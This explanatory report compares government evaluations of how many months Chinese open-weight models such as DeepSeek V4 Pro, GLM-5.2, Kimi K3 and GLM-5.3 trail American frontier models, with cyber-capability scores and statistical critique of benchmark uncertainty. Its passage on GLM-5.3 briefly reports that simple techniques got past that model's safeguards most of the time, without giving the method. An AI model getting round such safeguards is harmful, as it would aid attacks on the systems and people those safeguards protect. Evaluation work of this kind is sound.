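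CAISI doesn't publish the exact calculation behind its eight-month estimate. It says the American frontier tends to lead the Chinese one by roughly that much, and that V4 Pro performs similarly to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. It gives no margin of error for the lag. V4 Pro's score has a 95% interval of plus or minus 28 points, or just over half a month either way in the example above. But that interval doesn't account for the choice of benchmarks, which can make a much bigger difference.

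### Why DeepSeek's results implied two months

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI's table helps explain the disagreement. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests, and trailed it by a point on GPQA-Diamond. It trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points on the hacking puzzles, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, none of which DeepSeek included in its report.

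One possible reason is that DeepSeek's training data contained questions from the public tests, or ones very like them. But V4 Pro also did badly on the hacking puzzles, which are public, so the reason may instead, or also, be that it is weaker at long tasks and unfamiliar puzzles.

The lag also depends on how CAISI weights the tests. It gives each subject area equal weight, so in the V4 Pro evaluation, which covered five areas, ARC-AGI-2 counted as much as the three mathematics tests together. CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 used only four areas and left out ARC-AGI-2 without giving a reason, so the lags in the two reports are not strictly comparable.

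### GLM-5.2: six months behind overall, four in cyber security

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and NIST (2026) published CAISI's assessment on 17 July. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download) at its release. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which suggests a lag of about six months. The lag in cyber ability appears to be about four months, since GLM-5.2 was similar there to Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

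Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, however, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. CAISI took some care to test GLM-5.2 fairly, using Z.ai's recommended settings, reproducing two of the company's published results, and using Z.ai's prompt for the mathematics tests, where scores were 5–10% lower without it.

A model can be only a short time behind the frontier and still be much less capable if the frontier has just advanced sharply. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview only about two months before GLM-5.2 came out.

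### The "preliminary" assessment of Kimi K3

AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 23 July, a week after the model's release. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. The averages are better evidence than the single success, because one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%.

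Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. The test awards points for partial progress, so this score doesn't mean that the model produced a working attack for a third of the flaws. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. Kimi K3 achieved it for none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models achieved it for 20 on average.

UK AISI and CAISI call the assessment "preliminary" in its title and say the results come from "a small set of public and private benchmarks". The overall cyber score is based on 41 flaws in a single piece of software, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Their main finding is that Kimi K3 performs "significantly below" the latest American models. The exact size of the gap is uncertain, but it is large enough to support that finding.

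This finding is preliminary and covers only cyber security, and shortening it to "Chinese AI is well behind" would omit both limits. That summary might also suggest that Kimi K3 is harmless, although the institutes conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

### GLM-5.3 and the shrinking gap

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company considered the model so capable at finding and exploiting flaws that it delayed the public release of the weights, the files needed to run it, by two weeks. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) gives Z.ai's reported scores as 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double its previous model's, and 84.5% on another cyber test, CyberGym, where Anthropic's Mythos 5 had scored 83.8%.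 The article's headline describes the model as "edging past" Western rivals, but a 0.7-point lead on one test is weak support for that claim.

Outside tests confirmed that GLM-5.3 had improved greatly but did not show it ahead of the leading models. CAISI's assessment, published on 17 September, called it "the most cyber-capable open-weight" model, as quoted in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Japan's AI safety institute found that the model's ability to write attack code had more than doubled since GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). GLM-5.3 also completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by Irregular, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was Irregular's best result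 for an open model, but still behind the leading models.

Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic write that GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview could. If the two models are about equally capable, the lag in this skill was about four months. Anthropic benefits from the comparison, because it also reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64–100% of the time and never worked on its own protected models. Its estimate of GLM-5.3's ability still fits the other results. The frontier advanced again that September, when GPT-6 Astra came out.

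### AISI's estimate of four to seven months

AISI made its own estimate of the lag in cyber security by looking for an earlier closed model with similar results and counting the months between the two releases, rather than by using a trend line.

On UK AISI's shorter tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because AISI has few cyber ranges. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a particular hacking skill or because it can't keep a long plan going.

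CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag and AISI's of four to seven months can both be right. CAISI's figure is for V4 Pro across five subjects, while AISI's range is for cyber security alone and is based mainly on a newer model. Both measured GLM-5.2's ability at cyber tasks and matched it to Opus 4.6, which implies a lag of four months. V4 Pro's results also varied by task: AISI put it five months behind on short cyber tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the frontier even when it came out.

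The methods can also give different answers for the same model. Matching always measures the lag from an actual release, so a three-month gap between frontier releases can make the estimate jump by three months. A trend line smooths out such gaps, but also real jumps in ability.

AISI had put the lag at six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. But both bodies measure how long ago closed models were at the open models' level, and open models may take a different amount of time to reach today's frontier. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

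### Private tests and the choice of benchmarks

Outsiders can't check V4 Pro's scores on PortBench or the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2 because the questions are private. This guards against contamination, although the ARC-AGI-2 questions "may have been exposed to limited third-parties". CAISI checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond.

Because V4 Pro's weights are public, other researchers can repeat the seven public tests. But V4 Pro matched or beat Opus 4.6 on most of them, so they provide much less support for an eight-month lag. CAISI said in May that it planned to publish an in-depth description of PortBench, but its July report has only a short paragraph about the test.

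CAISI says it committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, in response to the charge that it picked benchmarks that make Chinese models look bad. This is a good safeguard against dropping tests on which V4 Pro did well, but it doesn't show that the set was balanced. A different but equally reasonable set might have given a lag of five months or ten. CAISI also used the same scaffold and budgets for every model, which may understate what open models can do.

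### How much cheaper DeepSeek's model is

CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The gap was much larger in AISI's comparison with Opus 4.5. On cyber tasks that both models always solved, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much.

The main reason is the choice of American model. CAISI excluded American models that cost significantly more per token than V4 Pro or did significantly worse on public tests, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. AISI chose a model with similar cyber ability, regardless of price. CAISI's comparison is useful to a buyer who wants to know whether an American model of similar quality and price exists, but it is misleading as a measure of how much cheaper Chinese AI is, because CAISI excluded the expensive American models.

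CAISI also says it left two benchmarks out of the cost comparison, one because its method couldn't handle the scoring and the other because of technical problems with GPT-5.4 mini. AISI's costs are uncertain too, because it used the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models through other providers.

### CAISI's interest in the result

CAISI measures the American lead for a government that wants to keep it. NIST (2026) wrote in February that the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in international discussions about AI evaluation. CAISI's reports on Chinese models don't address this conflict of interest directly.

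The comparisons include results that favour the Chinese developers, such as V4 Pro's lower costs. CAISI also publishes enough about its setup for others to repeat much of the work. Most reassuringly, AISI used different tests and matched GLM-5.2 to the same American model, and Britain would gain little from exaggerating the American lead. The conflict of interest is more likely to affect which subjects CAISI chooses and how it weights them than the individual scores.

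### Two meanings of accuracy

NIST has published two documents on how to run and report tests like these. The first, NIST AI 800-2, is CAISI's January draft on automated benchmarks. It covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST intends it mainly for technical staff at organisations that test AI systems. Public comment closed on 31 March, and NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version by early December.

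In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University researchers described their findings on the reliability of AI agents, which an average score doesn't show.

The second document, NIST AI 800-3, came out in February and distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. NIST's *New Report* defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and generalized accuracy as performance on the wider population of similar ones. The best estimate may be the same for both, but it is less certain for generalized accuracy because the test might happen to contain unusually easy or hard questions.

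Suppose a model attempts each of 100 questions ten times. It always answers 40 of them correctly, always gets 40 wrong and has an even chance on the other 20, for an average of 50%. If testers repeated the same test, only the 20 uncertain questions could change the score. The standard error of the benchmark accuracy is

√(20 × 0.5 × 0.5/10)/100 ≈ 0.007

or 0.7 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about 49% to 51%. For generalized accuracy, what matters is how much results vary between questions. The standard deviation of the 100 success rates is about 0.45, which gives a standard error of

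0.45/√100 = 0.045

or 4.5 points, and an interval of about 41% to 59%. Attempting each question 100 times instead of ten would shrink the first interval to less than a point either side but leave the second almost unchanged.

A model that scores 54% on the same test could therefore be clearly better on those 100 questions without being clearly better on questions of that kind in general. A claim of expert-level ability in a field usually needs an estimate of general accuracy, because the 100 questions matter only as a sample.

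NIST also recommends generalized linear mixed models, a statistical method closely related to item response theory. They can narrow the second interval but require more assumptions. When NIST applied this method to 22 AI models' answers on GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels poorly predicted which questions were hard for the AI models. Questions labelled "expert" were typically about as hard for them as questions labelled hard for undergraduates, so a correct answer to an "expert" question is weak evidence that a model has met a higher standard.

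### Whether CAISI follows NIST's guidance

CAISI's reports explain well how it ran the tests. They give the scaffold, token budgets and model settings, and the July report also describes which safeguards were on. They are weaker on uncertainty. The May report gives margins of error only for the overall scores, not for individual benchmarks.

The July report gives standard errors for the individual scores but doesn't say which kind of accuracy they are for. On the 285 hacking puzzles, GLM-5.2 scored 39.3%, plus or minus 2.9 points. The usual formula for a sample of questions gives the same figure:

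√(0.393 × 0.607/285) ≈ 0.029

This is suitable for generalized accuracy. Readers who are used to 95% intervals should roughly double it.

The margins for ExploitBench look too small for that purpose. GLM-5.2's is 0.9 points, although the test has only 41 flaws. CAISI checks up to 16 signs of progress for each flaw. The margins for all four models match what the formula would give for 41 × 16 × 3, or 1,968, independent results, which suggests that CAISI ran each task three times and counted every sign separately. But signs of progress on the same flaw are closely related, because a model that takes over the target has usually passed the earlier stages too. If GLM-5.2's scores on individual flaws had a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error for similar flaws would be 20/√41, or about 3.1 points.

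Even with a margin that large, Mythos Preview's lead of almost 36 points over GLM-5.2 would be clear. Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2, 32% to 24% in the joint assessment, would be much less certain, although comparing the two models' results on each flaw might confirm it.

CAISI still gives no uncertainty range for the lag in months, the number that most people will remember. It already draws confidence bands around its trend lines, so it could add a range with little extra work. It could also publish a second estimate based only on the public tests, which would show how much of the eight-month lag depends on questions that outsiders can't see.
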